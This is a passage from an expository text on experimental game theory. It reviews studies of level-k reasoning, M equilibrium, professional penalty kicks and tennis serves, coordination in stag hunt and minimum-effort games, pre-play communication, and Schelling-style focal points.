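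Neither model is an equilibrium concept, because the players' beliefs are wrong. Each player thinks the others reason less far than he or she does, and never learns otherwise. In the stag hunt, both models predict hare at every level above 0, since hare is the best reply both to someone who chooses at random and to someone who chooses hare. So they exclude the stag pair, even though it is an equilibrium, unless two level-0 players happen to choose it.

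Level-k predictions depend heavily on what level 0 does, which the modeller has to assume. A person's level also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found that people's estimated levels in one family of games poorly predicted their levels in another.

### Games with the same equilibrium and different behaviour

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had subjects play pairs of games, each only once. In each pair, equilibrium predicted behaviour well in one game but badly in the other, which had different payoffs.

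In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made the higher claim also pays a penalty R to the other. Each player does better by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of R. In an experiment, the same 50 students played with R at 180 and at 5. With the large penalty, nearly 80 per cent claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280.

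Level-k explains the contrast well. A level-1 player assumes the other player claims at random, so raising a claim c by one cent increases the player's expected payoff only while 300 − c − 2R is positive. The player therefore claims 290 when R = 5 and the minimum of 180 when R = 180. The equilibrium prediction may thus succeed with the large penalty for a reason that has little to do with equilibrium.

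Experience doesn't always move players toward equilibrium, either. Monica Capra and colleagues had earlier let players repeat a version of the game with claims from 80 to 200. Goeree and Holt report that when the penalty R was 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, away from the equilibrium of 80. When R was 80, the average claim in the last three rounds was 81.

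Their second example is matching pennies. The row player normally gets 80 cents if the choices match (top with left, or bottom with right) and 40 otherwise, and the column player gets the opposite. Changing only the row player's payoff for top and left should not change the row player's equilibrium strategy, because that strategy must keep the column player indifferent between left and right.

| Row's payoff for top and left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
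|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players chose the row with the larger possible payoff, and most column players seem to have expected this. When the payoff was 320, the column players chose left often enough that top earned the row players about 85 cents on average, compared with 74 for bottom. Most people on both sides therefore made the better choice, even though the choice frequencies were far from equilibrium. According to Goeree and Holt, Jack Ochs found that the row players' deviation persists when people play a similar game repeatedly.

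### Predicting a region instead of a point

Quantal response equilibrium can explain some of these results, but it requires correct beliefs. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, review experiments that asked subjects for their beliefs and found that those beliefs were generally wrong. In games with three actions per player, only 45 to 75 per cent of choices were best replies to the player's own stated beliefs. Both requirements of equilibrium, correct beliefs and best replies to those beliefs, therefore fail, although people do better than chance at both.

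M equilibrium replaces the two halves with weaker conditions:

1. Players choose an action more often if it has a higher expected payoff given their beliefs.
2. Their beliefs may be wrong, but must rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would.

For example, a hunter may think the other chooses stag 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 10 per cent. Hare is better in either case, so the mistake does not change which action the hunter prefers.

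An M equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities together with a set of beliefs. The stag hunt has one M equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag at least 2/3 of the time, and one in which both choose it at most half the time. Together these cover 13/36 of the square of joint strategies, or about 36 per cent, whereas the Nash equilibria have zero area. Pairs in which one hunter chooses stag and the other chooses hare are still excluded. The exclusion is much stronger in larger games. With three players who have three actions each, all the M equilibria together cover less than a sixth of the possible joint strategies.

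Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium on five versions of matching pennies. The versions differed only in constants added to both of a player's payoffs against a given action of the opponent, so the gain from choosing one action over the other stayed the same. Nash equilibrium, logit quantal response, level-k and cognitive hierarchy each predict the same behaviour in all five versions. Subjects played each version for eight rounds, against a new opponent every time, and both their choices and their beliefs differed between versions. Yet the average choices and beliefs all lay inside the M equilibrium, and 65 per cent of choices were best replies to stated beliefs.

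M equilibrium did less well on two games with three actions each. Both have a single Nash equilibrium, which players could find by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, but average behaviour was far from it over fifteen rounds. In one of the games, average play did not match any of the four M equilibria either. Goeree and Louis suggest that subjects were aiming at different equilibria. That may be right, but a mixture of several equilibria is much easier to fit to the data than a single one. M equilibrium is more useful as a minimum standard for more exact theories to meet than as a precise forecast.

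### Comparing the models on thousands of games

Researchers who test only a few games of their own choosing can easily favour one theory. To avoid this, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) randomly generated 2,416 two-player, two-action games, keeping only those with a pure equilibrium. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, reports 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and learned no results until the end.

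Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each action, and used its accuracy as a practical upper limit. They scored the other models on a scale from 0 per cent, the accuracy of random prediction, to 100 per cent, the accuracy of the neural network.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with noisy choices and risk aversion | 82% |
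| Level 2, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| Reasoning level and noise both vary between games | 97% |

Nash equilibrium can score poorly even when most people choose the equilibrium action, so the 24 per cent figure is not how often people chose it. If a game has a single pure equilibrium, the theory predicts that everyone will play it. When 70 per cent do, the squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a prediction of 50 per cent. On this measure, the equilibrium prediction beats an even split only if more than 75 per cent of people follow it. Adding noise to any theory's predictions would partly correct this problem. The comparison therefore understates how well Nash equilibrium describes what most people do, but it is a fair test of the claim that the other joint strategies are impossible.

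In the two highest-scoring models, a neural network sets the amount of noise for each game. People respond less to differences in expected payoff when a game is complicated, for example because it takes more steps of reasoning or involves awkward trade-offs between payoffs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer and were less sure of their choices, but both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

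These results help separate limited reasoning from noisy choice. Quantal response equilibrium allows noisy choice but assumes correct beliefs, while the original level-k model limits reasoning but has no noise above level 0. In 2017, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared models on pooled data from earlier experiments and found that combining limited reasoning with noisy choice predicted behavior better than either alone. Both comparisons concern people meeting a game for the first time, and the bonus in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was at most 50 cents. People with years of practice and much more at stake could behave differently.

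### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes are such people. In a penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper usually has to choose a side before seeing where it is going. The payoffs are also fairly clear, since the kicker wants to score and the goalkeeper wants to prevent it.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). The table gives the percentage scored. A kicker's natural side is the side they shoot to more easily.

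| | Goalkeeper dives to natural side | Goalkeeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| **Kick to other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

In equilibrium, both sides must give the kicker the same chance of scoring. If g is the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the natural side, then

69.9g + 92.9(1 − g) = 95.0g + 58.3(1 − g),

so g is about 58 per cent. The same calculation for the goalkeeper implies that kickers should choose their natural side 61 per cent of the time. The observed figures were 58 per cent for goalkeepers and 60 per cent for kickers. For nearly all of the players with at least 30 penalties, Palacios-Huerta could not reject the hypothesis that both sides worked equally well. Their choices also showed no pattern from one penalty to the next.

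Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues. As their model predicts, kickers chose the middle of the goal more often (about 17 per cent of the time) than goalkeepers did (about 2 per cent). Most players took only a few penalties, so the researchers had to pool data from players of different abilities. They worked out which predictions still hold after pooling and found that the data were consistent with those predictions.

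Tennis provides more observations for each player. Mark Walker and John Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), examined serves in ten matches between leading men. They divided the points into forty groups, by server and the side of the court he served from. In equilibrium, serves to the receiver's left and right should win equally often. Walker and Wooders rejected this at the 5 per cent level in only one of the forty groups, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. However, the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random. Laboratory subjects make the same mistake to a greater degree.

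These tests can easily miss a real difference because a group has only about 75 serves. If a group were split evenly between the two sides, and serves won 70 per cent of the time to one side and 60 per cent to the other, a standard test would detect the difference only about 15 per cent of the time.

Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later analysed almost half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches, enough to detect much smaller differences. Men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, and women's were somewhat further from it. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium, as one would expect if playing equilibrium takes skill.

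But *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong, finds that most of the elite servers it studied could have won more often with a different strategy. It considers the chance of winning a whole service game instead of a single point, and allows one serve to affect the success of the next. The two results are compatible, because a player can equalise win rates on average and still miss opportunities that depend on the score or on earlier serves. Play that fits equilibrium impressively in a simple model of tennis therefore fits less well once the model includes the score and earlier serves.

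### A lottery in Sweden

In 2007 a Swedish lottery offered a game with an unusual equilibrium. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and the winner was the player with the lowest number that nobody else chose. Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer studied the game's first seven weeks in *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011). About 54,000 people entered on an average day, for a prize of at least 100,000 kronor.

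Östling and colleagues assumed that the number of entrants varies randomly around its average, according to a Poisson distribution. In the symmetric equilibrium, every number in use must be equally likely to win. If x is the expected number of people who choose a given number and y is the expected number who choose the next one up, this requires

eʸ = eˣ − x.

If ten people are expected to choose one number, 9.9995 should choose the next number. If two are expected, 1.68 should choose the next. The frequencies therefore stay almost level across a long range of numbers and then fall steeply. With 54,000 players, about eleven should choose the number 1, and hardly anyone should choose a number above 5,500.

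No one could have expected players to work out the equilibrium. In the first week they chose very low and very high numbers too often, and numbers just below the steep fall too rarely. Over the seven weeks their choices moved much closer to equilibrium, although statistical tests still rejected an exact match. A cognitive hierarchy model explains some of the early deviations. Erik Mohlin, Östling and Wang later proposed that people learn by choosing numbers close to recent winning numbers, which does not require calculating the equilibrium.

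Östling and colleagues also ran a smaller version in the laboratory, where they could control the number of players and the prize. The students' behaviour followed a pattern similar to that in the field. Experience with this game therefore seems to matter more than where people play it.

### Whether skill carries over

If professionals have learned to randomise, they might do so in unfamiliar games too. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional footballers play two games for money in a laboratory. One game had the same structure as a penalty kick but made no mention of football. The professionals came close to the equilibrium frequencies, and their choices showed little pattern from one round to the next. Students without that professional experience did worse.

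Later work makes this result doubtful. Wooders re-examined the data in 2010 and found that the professionals matched the equilibrium frequencies too exactly for players who were choosing at random. Those who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second, as if to compensate. In the same year, Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested American professional soccer players, poker professionals and bridge players, and found that none of these groups played close to equilibrium. They concluded that the players probably couldn't transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting.

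Professional athletes have practised one game against strong opponents for years, and those who are easy to exploit tend not to remain professionals. Their behaviour is good evidence for Nash's claim that experience can lead to equilibrium, but it gives little reason to expect people to play an equilibrium in a game that is new to them.

Penalty kicks and tennis points are also zero-sum games, so a player can arrive at an equilibrium strategy without predicting the opponent correctly, by choosing the strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. In the stag hunt, players who follow this cautious rule always hunt hare, so equilibrium play in sport does not show that hunters would predict one another correctly.

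Sports also do not test equilibrium selection, because these games normally have only one equilibrium. Field studies of games with several equilibria, such as the work on airlines, have mostly estimated the payoffs by assuming that players play an equilibrium, so those estimates cannot test that assumption. In a laboratory, experimenters can at least fix the money and information each player receives, and can run the same multiple-equilibrium game many times.

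## Experiments on which equilibrium people reach

The best-known experiment on choosing among equilibria is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with seven actions instead of two. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who chooses effort e when the lowest effort is m gets, in dollars,

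0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10e.

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. A player's best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven pure equilibria, one for each level of effort. All seven are strict, so the usual refinements eliminate none of them. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7.

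### Group size and history

Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991) describes an experiment in which students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16 and learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached the lowest possible effort. In some sessions the experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never cost a player anything. Within five rounds, 96 per cent had chosen it, so the students had evidently understood the payoffs. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent fell to the lowest possible effort within five rounds, despite their recent success.

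Raising one's effort by a step costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 50 per cent. In a group of fifteen whose members choose independently, each of the other fourteen must be at least 95 per cent likely to make the higher effort. In a group of two, the other player need only be just over 50 per cent likely to do so.

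The same payoffs led to very different behaviour in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but there was no clear trend when partners changed every round. That is unsurprising, because risk dominance doesn't favour either of two neighbouring equilibria in a pair. At each one, a player who switches alone to the other equilibrium's effort loses 10 cents. Fixed partners have a further reason to try a high effort, because a player who accepts a low payoff now may persuade the other to choose a higher effort later. Their success is therefore weak evidence that payoff dominance guides people who meet once.

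*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports a similar contrast in a stag hunt studied by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton. In the first round, 60 per cent of players with a fixed partner chose the risky action, compared with 30 per cent of those whose partners would change. Nobody had yet seen anyone else play, so the difference must have come from the prospect of meeting the same partner again.

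Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran games in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine almost always settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium that matched their first median. A single low choice usually leaves the median almost unchanged, whereas it lowers the minimum for everyone. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the penalties for deviating also differed between the two kinds of game, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the median rule alone. But groups that played the same median game faced identical payoffs, and their starting point determined which equilibrium they reached.

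Other experimenters have also seen groups fall to the lowest effort, some with as few as six people. They have found ways to prevent it, such as lowering the cost of effort, raising the reward for success or letting people play for longer. Roberto Weber started with small groups and added members slowly, telling newcomers how the group had played. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from many such results that failure to reach the best equilibrium is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The evidence supports their conclusion about what experimenters can achieve in the laboratory. Their claim about the outside world depends on how often real groups have these advantages, which the experiments don't measure.

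### Stag hunts with the same best replies

In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three stag hunts that had the same best replies but different incentives to choose them. In each, stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 0.8.

| Incentive | Both stag | Both hare | Hare against stag | Stag against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
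| Strong | 45 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Medium | 45 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak | 45 | 12 | 42 | 0 |

With the strong incentive, a player who chooses stag when the other chooses hare loses 40, compared with 12 under the weak one. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the data from this experiment and seven others. Between the first round and the eighth, the share choosing stag fell from 53 to 31 per cent with the strong incentive, from 70 to 55 per cent with the medium one, and from 75 to 71 per cent with the weak one. The figures for the weak incentive include a later repetition of that game by other researchers.

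Risk dominance ranks the equilibria the same way in all three games, because the ratio of the losses is always 1 to 4. The best-reply invariance axiom, which Harsanyi and Selten used to derive risk dominance, therefore leaves out something that affects behaviour. That factor may not be the incentive, because the strong-incentive game is also the one in which players gain least by reaching the stag pair instead of the hare pair (5, compared with 25 and 33 in the other two).

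*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) discusses two games by Kendall that help to separate these explanations. In both, a player loses 11 by deviating alone from the stag pair and 13 by deviating alone from the hare pair, so the incentives are identical. The games differ in how much better the stag pair is than the hare pair. In the first round, 81 per cent of players chose stag in the game with the larger advantage and 64 per cent in the other. By round 75 the shares were 88 and 50 per cent. A larger advantage doesn't change the best reply to any given belief about the other player, but it can change the belief, since a player may expect the other to find the higher payoff attractive too.

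Silva proposes a measure called relative salience to predict whether people choose stag or hare. It is the probability that a person chooses stag when looking at the equilibrium payoffs, divided by the probability that they choose hare when looking at the possible losses, with both probabilities estimated from rescaled payoffs. Across ten experiments with 33 different games, it predicted choices better than risk dominance and other existing measures did. For the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the two probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.56, giving a ratio of 1.1, which leans slightly towards stag. However, Silva finds that groups need a stronger lean to settle on stag than to settle on hare, so a ratio this close to 1 predicts little.

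### Risk dominance and the basin of attraction

A more modest measure treats risk as a matter of degree, without a sharp dividing line. The basin of attraction of stag is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. It is 1/3 in the standard stag hunt. Stag is risk-dominant if its basin exceeds 1/2.

The pooled experiments had 970 subjects in 90 sessions. In both games where stag was risk-dominant, at least 96 per cent of subjects chose it in the eighth round. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across sessions. People can therefore reach the better equilibrium even when it is not risk-dominant.

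Most of these games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. In each of fifteen rounds, seventy students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once with a new partner. Players always got 90 each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare, while the payoffs for choosing differently varied between games. The table shows the share choosing stag in seven of the games.

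| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Basin of stag | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

Risk dominance isn't sufficient to determine which equilibrium people reach either. The third game has the same basin of attraction as the standard stag hunt, and by the end nine in ten students chose hare. In the fourth, stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet fewer students chose it than in the second, where it is only payoff-dominant. Results also differed between sessions of the fifth game, where the share choosing stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

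Keser and Vogt report a similar failure in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* Only half of their subjects chose the action that belonged to an equilibrium favoured by both payoff dominance and risk dominance. A conflict between the criteria can't explain this, so Keser and Vogt propose a modified form of risk dominance. The fourth game in the table makes their result seem less likely to be peculiar to one experiment.

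The size of the basin is a better rough guide, because the share choosing stag tends to rise with it and the relation strengthens with experience. But other features of the experiment also matter. When Dal Bó and colleagues had students play a single game instead of sixteen, the share choosing stag was much higher. In one game, with a basin of 0.38, the share rose to a high level over the fifteen rounds when students played only that game, but was only 20 per cent in the last round when they played it among fifteen others. The extra mental effort of playing sixteen games doesn't seem to explain the difference, since students who played one game with five actions behaved much like those who played one with two.

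The most optimistic result comes from Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, who gave groups of eight a different stag hunt in each of 75 rounds and scrambled the names of the actions so that players couldn't simply repeat what had worked. Devetag and Ortmann report that in the last ten rounds about 90 per cent of choices were for the better equilibrium, even when it was the riskier one. The players seem to have learned a principle, payoff dominance, and not just an action. It probably helped that they knew they would keep meeting the same seven people, and that payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured the same equilibrium in about half of the rounds.

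### Talking before playing

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross ran an early test of communication in 1992. Each player got 1,000 if both chose the risky action, and a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better equilibrium 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce an intended action, and 90 per cent when both could.

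Messages also worked better than a record of past behaviour. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) used a stag hunt in which hunting hares paid 55 whatever the other player did. Pairs chose the same action 51 per cent of the time with no information, 84 per cent when one player could send a message, and 67 per cent when one could see what the other had done in the previous round. A past action shows what a player really did, but with a different partner, whereas a message is about play with the current one.

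Pre-play communication can help larger groups too. In Blume and Ortmann's (2007) *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, nine players each sent a number, and everyone saw how many had sent each number before choosing an effort. This helped groups reach the highest effort even in the minimum-effort game, where groups without messages usually do badly. A player who chooses high effort needs confidence that all eight others will too, and a public count of their intentions can build that confidence much faster than experience.

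### Two tests of Aumann's argument

In the games that Cooper and his co-authors and Duffy and Feltovich used, a player who intends to choose the safe action has nothing to gain by lying, so Aumann's argument that promises are uninformative doesn't apply. Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997) compared the game Cooper and his co-authors used in 1992 with one to which the argument does apply. In the second game, a player who chose the safe action got 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise.

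Without messages, students at the University of Manchester behaved almost identically in both games and mostly chose the safe action. In other sessions, both players announced an intention at the same time before each round. More than 80 per cent of announcements in both games were for the risky action, but the consequences differed:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announced the risky action | 148 pairs | 130 pairs |
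| Both then chose it | 93% | 25% |

The second game is also slightly riskier, because the risky action is worthwhile only if the other player chooses it with probability above 7/8, compared with 4/5 in the first. Even so, the drop from 93 to 25 per cent strongly supports Aumann's argument.

In a third game, by contrast, a player who chose the safe action wanted the other to choose it too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Messages helped players coordinate, but mostly on the safe equilibrium, which paid 900 instead of the risky equilibrium's 1,000. Only about half of the announcements were for the risky action, though when both players announced it, they both chose it 72 per cent of the time.

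Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, describes more fully the experiment mentioned earlier, in which most pairs reached the better equilibrium after one player sent a message. Students in Barcelona played three games to which Aumann's argument applies. One is the standard stag hunt with every payoff multiplied by ten and 50 pesetas added. The table combines the results from all three games.

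| | Both chose stag | Both chose hare | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Message, then action | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Action, then message | 38% | 44% | 18% |

When senders wrote their message before choosing a move, 94 per cent of those who promised to play stag did so. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of messages, only 12 per cent of those who promised to cooperate did so, so reluctance to break a written promise can't by itself explain the first result.

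As Farrell had suggested, a message was much less convincing when everyone knew that the sender had chosen an action before sending it. Charness could not distinguish these results statistically from those without messages, but only six groups played in this order. In two groups nearly everyone chose stag, in two nearly everyone came to choose hare, and two were still divided after ten rounds. This variation is better evidence that such messages are unreliable than that they have no effect.

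Neither the order of decisions nor risk alone can explain why promises worked in Barcelona and failed in Manchester. The Manchester students also sent their messages before acting, and promises worked in one of Charness's games that has the same threshold of 7/8 as the Manchester game. The two results are compatible because players in each place had a reason to keep behaving as they did. In Barcelona, senders kept 94 per cent of their promises, so receivers did better by believing them. In Manchester, players chose the risky action only about half the time even after both had announced it, which made suspicion the better policy.

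It is harder to say why the groups behaved differently. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that paper may be more convincing than a computer screen, and that the Barcelona students may have expected more of one another. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell which differences mattered. Aumann's strong claim, that a promise conveys no information, is false of the Barcelona students. The Manchester students' behavior confirms his weaker claim that an agreement to play an equilibrium, even the best one, may not be enough to ensure that people play it.

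### Public and private information

In the theory of global games, players are left with a single equilibrium when their private estimates of the payoffs differ slightly. If exact public information restores the other equilibria, publishing accurate economic figures could make currency crises harder to predict. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) examined this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, using a game modelled on a speculative attack, in which a risky action pays only if enough others take it. In some sessions everyone had the same information about the state of the economy, and in others each person had private information.

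Subjects used thresholds, taking the risk only when the state was favourable enough. Behaviour differed only slightly between sessions with private information and sessions with common information. With common information, the thresholds were further from the global-game prediction and closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so subjects took the risk somewhat more readily. Changes in the payoffs shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. The point at which groups switched actions was about equally predictable in both kinds of session.

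These results support the theory's prediction more than its explanation. In the theory, private uncertainty about payoffs removes the multiple equilibria, but subjects without that uncertainty were just as predictable, probably because they were still unsure what the others would do and responded to that uncertainty in similar ways. The results do not support the fear that public information destabilises behaviour.

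Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring strategic uncertainty in coordination games*, measured subjects' uncertainty about what others would do by finding the sure payment that each subject valued as highly as the chance to play a coordination game. From these amounts they could predict with reasonable accuracy whether groups would succeed in many different games. The best reply to the subjects' actual behaviour was close to the global-game solution, so a player may do well to follow that solution even when the others don't follow it exactly.

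Subjects' choices were also related to how averse they were to risk. Dal Bó and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no change when they paid students in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. Either the method doesn't work, or differences in risk aversion affect a group's behaviour less than an individual's.

### How often players fail to match

"Coordination failure" can mean two different things in experiments. Players may settle on the worse equilibrium, as the large groups did in the minimum-effort game, or they may fail to play any pure equilibrium because one player takes the risk and the other doesn't. Only the second is relevant to whether theorists may exclude non-equilibrium joint strategies.

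A single mismatched pair is little evidence against equilibrium play, since the mixed equilibrium also produces mismatches. But equilibrium can explain only a limited share of them. If stag is worth choosing only when the other player chooses it with probability at least q, then even a correlated equilibrium produces mismatches at most 2q(1 − q) of the time. In the standard stag hunt, this limit is 4/9. The table compares the limit with the average mismatch rate over ten rounds in four games.

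| Game | Limit | No messages | Messages before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, standard stag hunt | 44% | 39% | 12% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 38% | 49% | 16% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | 32% | 30% | 14% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | 22% | 27% | 47% |

Without messages, mismatches were near or above the limit in every game. Messages reduced them sharply in three games but made them much more common in the second Manchester game, where some players trusted the announcements and others exploited or doubted them. The mismatch rate there was 47 per cent, more than twice the highest rate any correlated equilibrium allows.

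Play changed over time, which these averages do not show. In the third Manchester game without messages, half of the students took the risk in the first round and nobody did after the sixth, so every pair was then in equilibrium. In the Brown experiment's game with a basin of 1/3, 44 per cent chose stag at first, so random pairing would produce mismatches about 49 per cent of the time. By the last round only 10 per cent chose stag, which would reduce mismatches to 18 per cent. It is therefore much safer to rule out mismatches when people have played the same game for some time than when two strangers meet once.

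## Focal points, conventions and reasoning as a team

Strangers who meet only once can sometimes coordinate well. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Any place and time would work if both people chose the same ones, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

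Schelling called an answer like this a focal point. It stands out to both players, which helps each guess "what the other expects him to be expected to do". What stands out depends on who the players are and what they both know, so on Schelling's view nobody can tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium people will choose.

### Ten identical boxes

Suppose two players each choose one of ten boxes, and both get 1 if they choose the same box and nothing otherwise. Each box gives a strict equilibrium, and all ten equilibria pay the same. If a theory recommended the third box, it would have to recommend a different one after someone rearranged the boxes, although the payoffs had not changed. A theory that considers only a game's mathematical structure, as Harsanyi and Selten required, must therefore treat the boxes alike and tell each player to choose at random. The players then match with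 probability

10 × (1/10)² = 1/10,

or 1/n with n boxes.

Now suppose one box is red and the rest are blue. If 80 per cent of people choose the red box and the others choose evenly among the blue ones, two people match about 64 per cent of the time. They match more than six times as often as they would by choosing at random, because they use the boxes' colours, which the theory leaves out.

If a defender of the theory added the colours to the description of the game, the theory would then need to explain what players do with them, which depends on how people see and classify things. Colman concludes that standard assumptions about rationality cannot explain how people select focal points, even though they do it easily.

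### Precedent

The philosopher David Lewis applied Schelling's idea to repeated situations in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, a telephone call is cut off. If both people call back, each finds the line engaged, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. If the original caller rang back last time, the precedent makes that solution stand out, so both people expect it and follow it again. Each success strengthens the expectation, and eventually a whole town may share the habit.

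Lewis called a regularity of this kind a convention if people conform to it, expect others to conform and prefer to conform when others do. There must also be an alternative that would have served if everyone had followed it instead, and all of this must be common knowledge. He further required that people who conform want others to conform too. A habit of hunting the stag together meets these conditions. A habit of hunting hares is a strict equilibrium but fails the last condition, at least with the payoffs of the standard stag hunt, because each hunter would get 3 instead of 2 if the other hunted the stag.

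Margaret Gilbert objected in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that rationality alone gives nobody a reason to follow a precedent. After a dropped call, the original caller should ring back only if the other person is going to wait, and the other person should wait only if the original caller is going to ring back. If the original caller rang back last time, that doesn't break the circle for two people who know only that both are rational, because each still needs a reason to think that the other will follow the precedent.

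Lewis's answer is that people tend to choose whatever stands out when they have no stronger reason to choose anything else. Anyone who knows this has a reason to choose it too. In the game with ten boxes, even a slight tendency is enough, because the best reply is whichever box the other player is most likely to choose. The answer seems right about people, but Gilbert's point about reason still holds, because the tendency is a fact of human psychology. The answer also helps less with the hunters, since each needs the other to choose stag with a probability above 2/3.

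### Picking and matching

If Lewis's account is correct, people who are trying to match should choose what other people would pick for no particular reason. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared these two kinds of choice by asking two groups of students the same questions. One group could give any answer they liked. The other earned money by giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The table shows the most common answers.

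| Question | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| A positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

The answers were much more concentrated when students were trying to match. The results for names and coins fit Lewis's account, since students who tried to match converged on the answer that was most popular among those who answered freely. The results for years, numbers and colours don't fit it. For example, the best reply to someone who names a number freely is 7, and the best reply to someone who expects this is also 7, yet the students converged on 1. They seem to have looked for a rule that would single out one answer, such as "take the first number" or "take the present year".

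The account could still hold if the students were wrong about what others would pick. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden checked this in 2010 by asking some people to guess what others had picked. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) reports that these guesses also differed from the answers people gave when trying to match.

### When the players want different things

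Mehta and colleagues' students had no reason to prefer one match to another. Schelling expected focal points to work even when players preferred different matches, because each would rather have the smaller share than nothing. In one of his questions, three players represented the letters A, B and C, and each wrote down the three letters in some order. If all three orders agreed, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Fourteen of the sixteen people in C's position wrote ABC, although that order would give them the least.

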